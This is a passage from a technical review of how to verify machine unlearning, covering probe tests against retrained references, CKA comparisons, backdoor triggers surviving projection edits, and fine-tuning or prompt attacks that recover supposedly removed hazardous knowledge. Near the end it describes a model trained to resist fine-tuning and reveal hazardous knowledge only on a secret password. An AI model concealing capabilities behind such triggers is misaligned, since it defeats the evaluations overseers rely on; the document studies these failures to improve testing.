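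They reversed the effect by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. For example, if training had lowered x·k from 2 to 0.2, multiplying the key by 10 would bring it back to 2. Toxicity rose to 0.458, close to the original score, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The components for toxic language were therefore still usable. The closeness of the match is less informative, since a different multiplier could have given a different score.

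*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, tested whether weaker toxic neurons explained the effect of the training. The researchers took four models before DPO training, including GPT-2 medium, and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts across many other neurons, including some that push away from toxic language. Applying the shifts from four large groups of neurons reduced toxicity about as much as DPO, or more.

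The later study also found that the value vectors barely changed, so the evidence that DPO left them in place still holds. But amplifying a few neurons restored toxicity, even though weakening such neurons explained little of its disappearance. An intervention that restores a behaviour may therefore not be the reverse of how training suppressed it.

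## What should a test read on a model that never learned the feature?

A probe should usually score well above chance even on a model that never learned the feature, because the model can often represent it through related features. A network trained on cats and wolves but not dogs still detects fur, ears and snouts, and these may be enough to tell dogs from everything else. A score above chance after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that anything survived. It is better to compare the score with that of a retrained reference, which shows what a network of the same kind learns without the forget set.

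### Recognising classes the network never saw

Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, measured how well probes recognize forgotten classes from the activations of classifiers of photographs, faces and 3D shapes. In each of 21 settings, they chose some classes to forget, trained a linear probe on activations, using labels for all classes, and tested it on new examples of the forgotten ones. The linear probe averaged 80.1% accuracy on the original models and 78.4% on models retrained without those classes. A small neural network used as the probe scored 82.7% and 80.9%, respectively.

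These averages understate the effect of retraining. In 12 of the 21 settings, everything below the output layer was a frozen pretrained network and retraining replaced only the output layer, so the two probe scores were equal by design. The average difference of 1.7 points comes entirely from the other nine settings, where the difference averages about 3.9 points.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a linear probe recognised 75.5% of the forgotten images from the activations of a retrained network, but only 4.6% from those of a network with random weights. Most of the useful information must therefore have come from features that the retrained network had learned for other classes. Cai and colleagues also found that probes tended to recognise forgotten classes better after retraining when the original model was more accurate.

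Retraining made more difference in a task where networks outline objects in a scene. With five classes forgotten, a score for the overlap between the probe's outlines and the true ones fell from 67.6% to 42.3%. This may be because retraining taught the network to treat the forgotten objects as background.

### Why outputs cannot settle the question

A developer with a retrained reference might hope to avoid probes by comparing only the outputs of the two models. The proof by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that no output score can establish removal rules this out. Take any model g that passes the output test, such as the retrained reference itself. Let h_g(x) be its last hidden activation, V its output weights and b its offset, and let h_f(x) be the activation of the original model. Now build a model that computes both activations side by side but gives the second one zero weight:

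output = V·h_g(x) + 0·h_f(x) + b = g(x)

This model has the same outputs as g on every input, so it gets the same accuracy, membership inference result and distance from the retrained model's outputs. But a probe can give h_g zero weight and apply to h_f the weights that worked on the original model, so the best probe does at least as well as it did on that model. The team built such a model for the digit experiment. Its outputs matched the retrained model's exactly, but a linear probe explained 85.7% of the variance in whether an image belonged to the forgotten class, compared with 83.7% on the original model.

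*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a way to hide a signal from the outputs of an ordinary network without adding units. If the output weights ignore some direction z, then adding z to the activation of every forgotten image leaves the outputs unchanged, but a linear probe can detect the shift. A classifier with 512 numbers in its last hidden layer and ten outputs ignores at least 502 independent directions. Outputs can be enough in special cases. If an auditor already knows the features and only the linear output layer is in doubt, the outputs on enough different inputs determine that layer's weights.

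### Comparing each layer with a band of retrained models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a measure called ProbeGap. The tester chooses the probes in advance and trains several reference models without the forget set, each from a different random seed. At every layer, the measure is

ProbeGap = |R(treated model) − average R of the retrained models|,

where R is a probe's score at that layer. The tester also reports the range of the retrained models' scores, called the band. A treated model above the band has probably hidden the data instead of removing it. Inside the band, this probe finds no difference from retraining. Below the band, the method has erased more than retraining would, which they call over-unlearning. This can itself reveal that someone singled out the class for removal. The formula drops the sign of the difference, so a ProbeGap without its band could mean either failure.

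The team used this approach to test the removal of cats from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. A new output layer, trained on the last hidden layer of models retrained without cats, recognised 65% to 67% of cats. Fine-tuning on the retain set and the unlearning method SalUn both left the score above this band. A projection edit, which removes the few directions that best separate the forgotten data from the rest, lowered it to 0%. Ranking the methods by lowest score would have put this edit first, although it changed the network more than retraining without cats would. In the earlier digit experiment, none of the approximate methods scored within the band on every probe.

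### What image classifiers keep after unlearning

Comparing a result with one from a model that never learned the feature can reverse its interpretation. On CIFAR-10, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports linear-probe accuracy of 75% for SCRUB and 77% for models that never saw the class. SCRUB's 75% is therefore not clear evidence that information survived, even though its accuracy at the output is 0%. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on forgotten classes, using the last hidden layer.

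| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Random-label | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
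| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 67.6% | 61.1% |

In the two single-class columns, every method reduced output accuracy to 3.8% or less. On CIFAR-10, random-label and SalUn stayed close to the original model and far above the retrained one, so they probably suppressed the class. NegGrad+ and SVD fell below the retrained model.

The single-class results on CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret, because the probe did better on retrained models than on the originals. Some of this may be chance, given that there were only five test classes, with large differences between them. It may also be because a network fits its own training images more tightly than new ones. Images of a class it never saw are equally spread out in the training and test sets, so the probe may draw a wider boundary around them and catch more of the test images. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this explanation: in retrained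 models, the probe's accuracy on retained classes was 90.5%, compared with 94.7% for the models' own output layers.

When the forget set contained groups of classes, all six methods scored above the retrained models, by at least 24 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The ten CIFAR-100 classes formed two complete groups of related classes, so the retrained networks were not trained on the most similar classes either. The SVD models had hardly forgotten these larger sets even at the output, where their accuracy on them was still above 55%. For the other five methods, the gap over the retrained models is much better evidence of surviving features than a high score alone.

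The paper also explains how a classifier can stop predicting a class while its activations stay the same. In a well-trained classifier, the output weights for a class point towards the average activation of that class. Under idealised assumptions, raising the loss on the forgotten class turns its weights to point the opposite way, even if the activations don't change. In practice, when only the output layer was trained to forget one CIFAR-10 class, all seven methods tested reduced accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less and kept accuracy on the others between 93% and 94.5%.

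Probes measure one feature at a time. Yong and colleagues instead compared the overall arrangement of activations, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Networks trained from different seeds can store the same features along different axes, so comparing their activations number by number would be misleading. CKA compares which images each network places close together. If X and Y hold the centred activations of two networks, with one row per image, then

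CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (|XXᵀ| · |YYᵀ|).

Each entry of XXᵀ measures the similarity of two images, and CKA is the cosine between two such tables of similarities. Rotating the activations does not change CKA, and CKA is 1 when the two arrangements are identical.

Yong and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without airplanes. On airplane images, the CKA between pairs of these networks was mostly between 0.78 and 0.84. The average CKA with them was 0.58 for the original network, 0.52 for SCRUB, 0.60 for SSD and 0.63 for POUR-D, although the last three almost never classified airplanes correctly. Yong and colleagues then added five more measures and checked how often each model fell outside the range of the retrained networks when they resampled those networks. All seven methods were clearly outside the range on every measure, except that POUR-P was inconclusive on two. Another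 retrained network, tested as a control, passed on five measures and was inconclusive on the sixth.

Low CKA similarity to a retrained network doesn't show that the forgotten class is still there. A linear probe recognised 46.0% of airplanes from SCRUB's activations, 45.1% from a retrained network's and 98.2% from the original's. SCRUB closely matched the retrained network on the probe, but by CKA it was less similar to that network than the original was. SCRUB had changed the network in ways that retraining would not, including how it represented the other nine classes. UNSIR's CKA was only 0.02, but UNSIR had damaged the whole network, leaving it with 28% accuracy on the other classes.

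The comparison of four layers also shows why agreement with a retrained network at an early layer is weak evidence of removal. At the first three layers, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Except for two methods that had damaged earlier layers, the methods differed clearly only at the last hidden layer. The comparison used a single retrained network, so it gives no range for how much CKA varies between retrained networks.

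### When retraining removes too little

Retraining is the natural standard if the aim is to remove the influence of data, but some purposes require more. Cai and colleagues imagine a face-recognition service that deletes a person on request but still releases activations to its customers. A customer with photographs of that person could train a new classifier to recognise them. In their face experiment, probes recognised a single forgotten person 98.9% of the time, whether or not the model had been retrained.

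The ERASE-M method moves each activation from a forgotten class to the region of a randomly chosen remaining class, matching that region's centre and shape. Across the 21 settings, linear probes then recognised 0.04% of the forgotten images and neural-network probes 0.09%. With the linear eraser LEACE, these figures were 22.8% and 71.0%. But ERASE-M edits only the activations that the service releases. The network's weights still hold everything it learned, so anyone with the weights could bypass the edit. The low scores are therefore evidence only about what customers can learn from the released activations.

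*An Illusion of Unlearning?* also treats a score below the retrained models as a success. It ties the output weights for each class to that class's average activation, so an unlearning method can't stop the model from predicting a class just by turning the class's weights away from its activations. With this change, UNSIR's probe score on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, far below the 77.4% for retraining, while output accuracy on the forgotten class rose to 12.9%. ProbeGap would count the low probe score as over-unlearning, but it would be progress for the face service.

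### A backdoor below the edit

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and relabelling them as a chosen class. The network then tends to assign that class to any image with the trigger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of their CIFAR-10 training images with one of three triggers: a small white patch (BadNets), a faint noise image (Blended) or a slight distortion (WaNet). They assumed the defender had found only a tenth of the poisoned images.

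After retraining without the known poisoned images, the attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, because the model learned the trigger from the remaining ones. A retrained model is a poor reference when the forget set is incomplete, and the right comparison here is a network trained without any poisoned images. The projection edit removed the directions that separated the known poisoned images from clean ones, either at the last hidden layer or at a middle one. It cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but the trigger was still present in the layers below the edit.

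| Attack success | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the output, after the edit | 1.5% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Probe just before a last-layer edit | 94% | 100% | 73% |
| The same probe on a clean network | 1.5% | 58% | 2.4% |
| At the output, one training step after a last-layer edit | 97% | 100% | 76% |

The probe reached 58% for the noise image on the clean network, which had never seen that image. The evidence that the Blended trigger survived is therefore the 42-point difference between 58% and 100%, rather than the full 100 points.

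The single training step used 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones. On a clean network, the same step left the attack's success rate at 1% to 2%. After a middle-layer edit, the trigger took about five steps to return, with a range of one to ten. The researchers also tried to teach the edited networks a new trigger of the same type, which worked on only 1% to 6% of images after one step. The fast return was therefore specific to the planted trigger. The researchers had first planned to use a second noise image as the control, but the network already responded to it, and it activated the Blended backdoor on 99.9% of images.

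### Models that allow exact deletion

The same researchers also built models in which a cheap deletion provably gives the retrained model. A fixed formula, designed before anyone looks at the data, turns each image into features φ. Only the output weights depend on the data. With one feature, labels y and a penalty λ on large weights, the best weight is

w = Σφy / (Σφ² + λ).

Suppose three examples have (φ, y) equal to (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 0), and λ = 1. The sums of φy and φ² are 3 and 6, so w = 3/(6 + 1) = 3/7. To delete the second example, we subtract its contributions, 2 and 4. The sums are then 1 and 2, so w = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. Training on the other two examples from the start gives the same w.

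The full system also chooses λ using validation data and labels additional images itself, and a deletion could change any of these choices. The team proved that a choice can't change if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a bound calculated from the shift in the weights, so only choices with smaller leads need rechecking. In 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, the result matched retraining every time, up to rounding error.

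The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. With hand-designed features and only 1,000 labelled images to learn from, the system classified 49.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, which fell to 45.5% after it labelled additional images for itself. A simpler version with 45,000 labelled images reached about 66%, and an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 92.7%. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data.

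A probe on these models' features scores the same before and after exact deletion, and would score the same after retraining, because the features never change. An attacker who could compare the models before and after deletion could identify the deleted records with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98, and so learn who asked for deletion.

### When nobody can retrain the model

Training a frontier language model from scratch is too expensive to repeat several times to check one removal. A band built from few retrained models also gives many false alarms. If a treated model were equivalent to n retrained ones, its score would fall outside their range with probability 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. With five references this happens one time in three, and with ten, 18% of the time. Reducing it to 5% takes 39 references. Testing several layers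 adds chances for a false alarm, so with few references only large gaps are good evidence.

A tester also can't borrow a reference score from another study. Linear probes on a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class recognised the missing class 77% of the time in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* and 45% of the time in the work of Yong and colleagues. Yong and colleagues started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained their probe for only ten passes through the data, and either choice could have affected the score. The reference model needs to be trained with the same recipe and tested with the same probe as the treated model.

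One substitute is invented facts, such as the fictitious authors in the patching study by Lee, Kim and Jo. No pretraining text mentions them, so making a reference model takes only a short fine-tuning run that leaves them out. But a method that removes a few recently learned facts may fail on knowledge learned from thousands of documents.

Developers can also train small models with and without the data, apply the unlearning method to those trained with it, and compare the two groups. The result may not hold for larger models. With the same settings on CIFAR-100, SCRUB reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.4% in a ResNet-18 but left it at 67.8% in the larger ResNet-50.

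Developers can also train a model on filtered data, as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* did with its oracle model. This comes closest to a true reference for a capability, but its quality depends on the filter. In the backdoor experiment, removing only a tenth of the poisoned images had almost no effect. If a filter misses many relevant documents, the reference learns the topic too, and a treated model that still has the knowledge can get a similar test result.

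If no second model is available, a tester can look for something comparable that the treated model never learned, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their new triggers. For a language model, this could be a similar topic that emerged after its training data ended. The comparison is fair only if the new topic is about as close to the model's other knowledge as the removed topic, which is hard to check.

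## Does fine-tuning reveal what unlearning left in the weights?

Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that unlearning has hidden, but only if the fine-tuning data could not have taught the model that knowledge. If a model is fine-tuned on a forgotten fact and then answers correctly, the answer may come from the old weights or from the new data. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by fine-tuning on some forgotten facts and testing on others. On facts from pretraining, the treated models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy. If such a test recovers nothing, the knowledge may be gone, or the fine-tuning may have failed to bring it out.

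### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger define removal in terms of the weights. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If unlearning has removed it, the treated weights would look the same, apart from chance, in a world where the answer was 1949. With Y as the answer, θ as the trained weights and U as the unlearning method, the condition is

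I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information. The definition applies only to facts that a model can't guess from its other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a language model, so they estimate it with a test:

1. Collect independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others, and split them into five groups.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
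3. Fine-tune the treated model on four of the groups.
4. Test it on the fifth.

For example, the training groups might include the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and the test group might include the year Pac-Man came out. The first date doesn't reveal the second. But if unlearning has only taught the model to avoid such questions, fine-tuning on four groups may also remove the avoidance for the fifth.

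Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pretraining. The first contained questions about the years of twentieth-century events. The second contained exam questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with different subjects in the training and test groups. The third came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They cut its 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785 to prevent overlap between facts. A fourth dataset contained the birth years of invented people, which they first taught to the model by fine-tuning.

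They applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. The second method, gradient difference, raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The third trains the model on a sentence for each wrong option. By the definition above, this could even leak the answer, because the right option is the only one left out. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option questions for the tests, so a model that had forgotten the facts in only one format would not pass.

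The 88% is the treated model's accuracy on the test group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing is right 25% of the time. If the original scored 70%, a model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 36.6 of the 45 points above guessing, or 81%. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge had survived. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dataset of years, fine-tuning still brought back most of the forgotten answers even when RMU reduced accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%.

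### Why invented facts are a misleading test bed

The result was different for the invented birth years, where recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model that had never learned the birth years, and it reached at most 31.2% on the test group. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birth years would get.

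Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes to a model, which unlearning can easily reverse. Many benchmarks use invented facts that the model learns by fine-tuning, and these could make an unlearning method look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger had only one such dataset, and a small flaw in it changed the result. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and fine-tuning after unlearning recovered the information. When they replaced the duplicates, fine-tuning no longer recovered most of the information unlearned with gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

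The wording of the training texts may explain part of the difference. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models invented biographies and varied how they presented each fact. Facts seen in three wordings were harder to unlearn than facts seen in one. Unlearning was also much harder when a passage mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Pretraining often presents a fact in many wordings and alongside other facts, so both effects could make pretrained facts harder to remove. However, unlearning worked better overall when all the facts, including those to keep, came in three wordings than when they all came in one.

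### When the test teaches the answers

The held-out design fails if the training questions contain clues to the test answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found this problem in questions based on TOFU, a widely used benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had never learned its facts, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the other questions still rose significantly, so the questions must have contained patterns that helped with the answers. For example, if the correct option tended to be the most detailed one, a model could learn this from any sample of questions. A tester could then mistake the improvement for knowledge that survived unlearning.

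Deeb and Roger's control with an untaught model rules out a large effect of this kind for the birth years. They had no such control for facts from pretraining, but a later experiment provides indirect evidence. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same test on similar datasets with an unlearning method designed to resist relearning. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the held-out questions was only 30.9% for years, 26.4% for biology and 31.6% for cybersecurity. If the training questions had revealed much about the held-out questions, these scores should have been higher, unless the method also made such patterns harder to learn. Most of the recovery after other methods therefore probably came from information still in the weights.

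The objection is also less plausible when fine-tuning uses very little data. Feng and colleagues cite work by Łucki and co-authors in which RMU reduced a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

Feng and colleagues also apply their objection to tests that search for a prompt. In the same study by Łucki and co-authors, adding an optimised 100-token prompt raised accuracy on fewer than 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Each question has four options, so an answer takes 2 bits to encode, and 55% of the answers take about 1,430 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the prompt can carry about 1,500 bits, which is enough in principle to encode those answers.

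But the prompt's capacity is weak evidence that it contained the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, which could not have revealed the answers to the rest. The original model is a more plausible source, because the search also favoured prompts that made the treated model's activations resemble the original's. To show that a prompt can bring in outside knowledge, Feng and colleagues optimised one on a small model that had memorised the test. That prompt raised the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had not memorised the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. But it may only have helped the model handle multiple-choice questions. A prompt optimised on the ordinary model would have been a useful control.

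They recommend that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add to the model. Testers who set a budget still need a comparison model, since even a small training set can teach a useful pattern.

### Scores that rise without usable knowledge

The way a tester scores the answers can also change the conclusion. With the optimised prompt, a treated model picked the correct letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the correct answer only 26.3% of the time. Feng and colleagues found a similar difference after fine-tuning. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when they compared the probabilities of the four letters, but often did not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts, especially after NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model to make the forgotten text less likely. Relearning also took fewer examples when the fine-tuning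 data had the same format as the unlearning data. A model that fails in one format may therefore still have the knowledge.

A replication from August 2026 used six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different method to make it forget hazardous biology. It fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to biology. Before unlearning, the model had answered 73.2% of the biology questions correctly.

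| Method | Biology, before fine-tuning | Biology, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

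Mathematics problems can't teach a model virology, so the results for RMU and ILU-RMU are good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. Scores rose for all six methods, but only five count as recovery of biology in the replication. The exception is gradient difference, which had damaged the whole model. That model's general knowledge score rose even more than its biology score. The NPO-ILU result is also doubtful, because that model wrote incoherent text.

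The replication also examined the models' written reasoning, mainly after a different intervention that removed a direction from the activations. On questions where the answer had changed, the reasoning supported the correct answer only 40% of the time for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern. But even on questions the treated models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. Some of the poor reasoning therefore came from damage done by unlearning and isn't evidence against the recovery.

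### Relearning with and without the forgotten data

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting. They used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, to carry out 100 successive removal requests on the language model Yi-6B. With a low learning rate, the model's accuracy at predicting the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 16.8%, then rose to 80.8% after relearning. With a learning rate ten times higher, accuracy fell to 0% and recovered only to 2.1%. Measurements of the activations also showed that the arrangement of features stayed largely intact in the reversible cases and changed substantially in the irreversible ones.

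Neither result is much evidence about deletion. Much of the relearning used the forget set itself, and a final accuracy above the original suggests that the model was learning from it again. In the irreversible case, accuracy on retained text also fell to 0% and recovered only to 1.8%, so unlearning had ruined the whole model. Xu and colleagues reserve "irreversible forgetting" for cases where the loss is limited to the forget set, and none of their main results for Yi-6B met that condition.

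*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner experiment, which fine-tunes on retained data alone and includes a model retrained from scratch. It used ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with a forget set of 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. A network retrained without these images classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, brought accuracy down to around the same level, so their outputs suggested success. Fine-tuning on the retain set then left the retrained network's accuracy on the forget set unchanged but raised the unlearned networks' accuracy to nearly 100%.

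This is unusually strong evidence that the influence of the images had survived. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten images, and the retrained network shows how much the same fine-tuning improves recognition in a network that never saw them. The images had to be unusual, because a retrained network recognises typical airplanes almost perfectly without having seen those particular photographs, which would have left nothing to recover. When Siddiqui and colleagues added 100 of the forgotten images to the fine-tuning data, the retrained network improved slightly on the other forgotten airplanes, and that improvement measures how much it learned from those 100 images.

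The methods that resisted relearning best had moved the weights furthest from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that add noise to every weight or directly reward distance from the original model. These resisted relearning much better, but made the model somewhat less accurate on new images. Distance still doesn't prove removal, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing anything the network computes.

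### Checking the test on networks with readable weights

It is hard to say how often a relearning test is wrong about a large model, because nobody knows independently of the test whether the knowledge is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used networks small enough to check. Each network had two layers and learned a logical formula such as "(inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on) or (inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on)". Each bracketed set of inputs is a clause, which stands for one piece of knowledge. After training, certain neurons have large weights on exactly the inputs of one clause, so a researcher can see the clause in the weights.

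They erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent raised the loss on it. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network further on the clause, then moved the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They then fine-tuned each network for 60 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded when it again recognised 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause. The weight change below is a cosine distance, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 an unrelated one. The other columns give the median number of epochs this took with three kinds of fine-tuning data.

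| Erasure method | Weight change | Erased clause only | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | all runs failed | all runs failed |

The first two methods left the clause almost untouched in the weights. But after gradient ascent, fine-tuning on other clauses failed to bring it back in 54% of runs, so the test's sensitivity, its chance of finding knowledge that is present, was only 46%. A single run without recovery would have been weak evidence that the clause was gone.

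Fine-tuning on the erased clause has the opposite weakness, because it recovered the clause every time, even in the distilled networks, whose weights showed no trace of it. So in this version of the test, recovery alone isn't evidence that knowledge survived. The speed of recovery is informative, though, since the distilled networks took about twice as long as the others. Fine-tuning on all the clauses together separated the methods best, perhaps because the distilled networks' weights were already organised around the other clauses, which made it hard to add another.

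Kodama and colleagues also found that as a clause returned during fine-tuning, its weights moved almost exactly along the line of the change that erasure had made. If they had moved in random directions, only about 30% to 40% of the movement would have been along that line. Some of this alignment may be due to symmetry. The inputs in a clause all play the same role, so any change that strengthens or weakens the whole clause tends to affect their weights equally.

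Deeb and Roger ran a comparable check on a language model. They trained only the first half of its layers on invented birth years, until it was 98% accurate. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, leaving the first half unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birth years targeted for unlearning but was still 82% on others. Fine-tuning on some of the targeted birth years raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. Their test can therefore find hidden facts even when the model still answers similar questions. They expect the test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network.

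### What slow relearning shows

Slow relearning can mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the path back to it is long. Xiao and colleagues give a reason why the length of this path varies. They divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components. Unlearning mostly changed the few components with the highest variance, and fine-tuning often reversed over 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, they derived

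share reversed along component k ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·n),

where σₖ² is the variance along the component, n is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. When fine-tuning has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, MCU, therefore directs unlearning towards the low-variance components. On the cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, RMU reduced accuracy to 28.7%, but fine-tuning raised it to 54.6%. Adding MCU to RMU made little difference, as accuracy still rose to 53.9% after fine-tuning. A different base method scored 55.8% after fine-tuning. CIR, an existing technique that filters the training updates in a similar way, lowered this to 37.2%. Adding MCU lowered it further, to 31.6%. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited fine-tuning could not reliably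 reconstruct the low-variance components. But their formula also predicts very slow recovery for changes that are still reversible, so a low score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning could mean either that the change is irreversible or that it is slow to reverse.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning an explicit goal. Part of its method is to repeatedly mix the model's weights with random ones. If each round kept 90% of the current weights, 22 rounds would leave about a tenth of the original values. Enough rounds would erase the knowledge along with everything else the model had learned. Once a developer optimises for slow relearning, slow relearning is no longer independent evidence of removal, just as a probe's failure is weak evidence after training against that probe. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, another method meant to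 make fine-tuning difficult. After trying a wide range of training settings, they were able to fine-tune the treated model to the same accuracy as the fine-tuned original.

To interpret slow relearning, a tester needs to compare it with the learning curve of a model that was never taught the facts, using the same training data and settings. If the treated model learns faster, some of the knowledge probably survived. If the curves match, the test gives no evidence that any survived. If the treated model learns more slowly, the method has made it harder to train, and the knowledge could still be there. Teaching both models unrelated new facts would help to identify this case, since a model that is harder to train in general should learn those slowly too.

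The held-out design is a special case of this comparison. If the facts are independent of each other, a model that never learned them stays near chance accuracy on the test facts however long it trains on the others. The reference curve is therefore flat, and the tester doesn't need a second model. If the training data includes the test facts, the reference curve rises, and the tester needs a comparison model to measure how fast.

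For knowledge from pretraining, the best comparison model is again one trained on filtered data. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger warns that filtering is hard to do well. A large model may guess the missing facts from what remains, and a stricter filter may remove knowledge that the model needs for permitted tasks. A filter that removes too little can hide surviving knowledge here, as it can when testers compare probe scores. An overly strict filter would make the reference model learn too slowly, so ordinary learning in the treated model could look like surviving knowledge.

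Roger also describes how fine-tuning tests could miss hazardous knowledge that is still in the weights. If a developer found a way to make a model resist all fine-tuning, they could train it to use that knowledge only when a prompt contained a secret password. He considers such complete resistance unlikely, because every method he knew of had failed once someone changed the fine-tuning procedure.

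Skills are harder to test this way than facts. Deeb and Roger note that the ability to program doesn't divide easily into independent parts, because practice on some problems helps with others. For a skill, the reference curve is never flat, so without a comparison model a tester can't tell relearning from ordinary learning.

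## How much does a failed search say about a missing capability?

A failed search for a feature is weak evidence that a capability is missing. The search may have missed the feature, and a model can sometimes have the capability without it. Testers can estimate how often a search misses by running it on models in which they have hidden something. If the search finds only 8% of what they hid, failing to find a feature lowers the probability that it is there from 50% to about 48%.

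### Capabilities without the expected feature

A network can compose a concept from features that it uses for other purposes. Suppose a layer has one direction for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. These six directions can represent nine kinds of coloured shape. A list of the layer's features might have no entry for "red triangle", but a later layer can detect one by adding the readings for "red" and "triangle" and checking whether the sum is above a threshold. Deleting the "red" direction would stop the network from recognising red triangles, but it would also stop it from recognising red squares.

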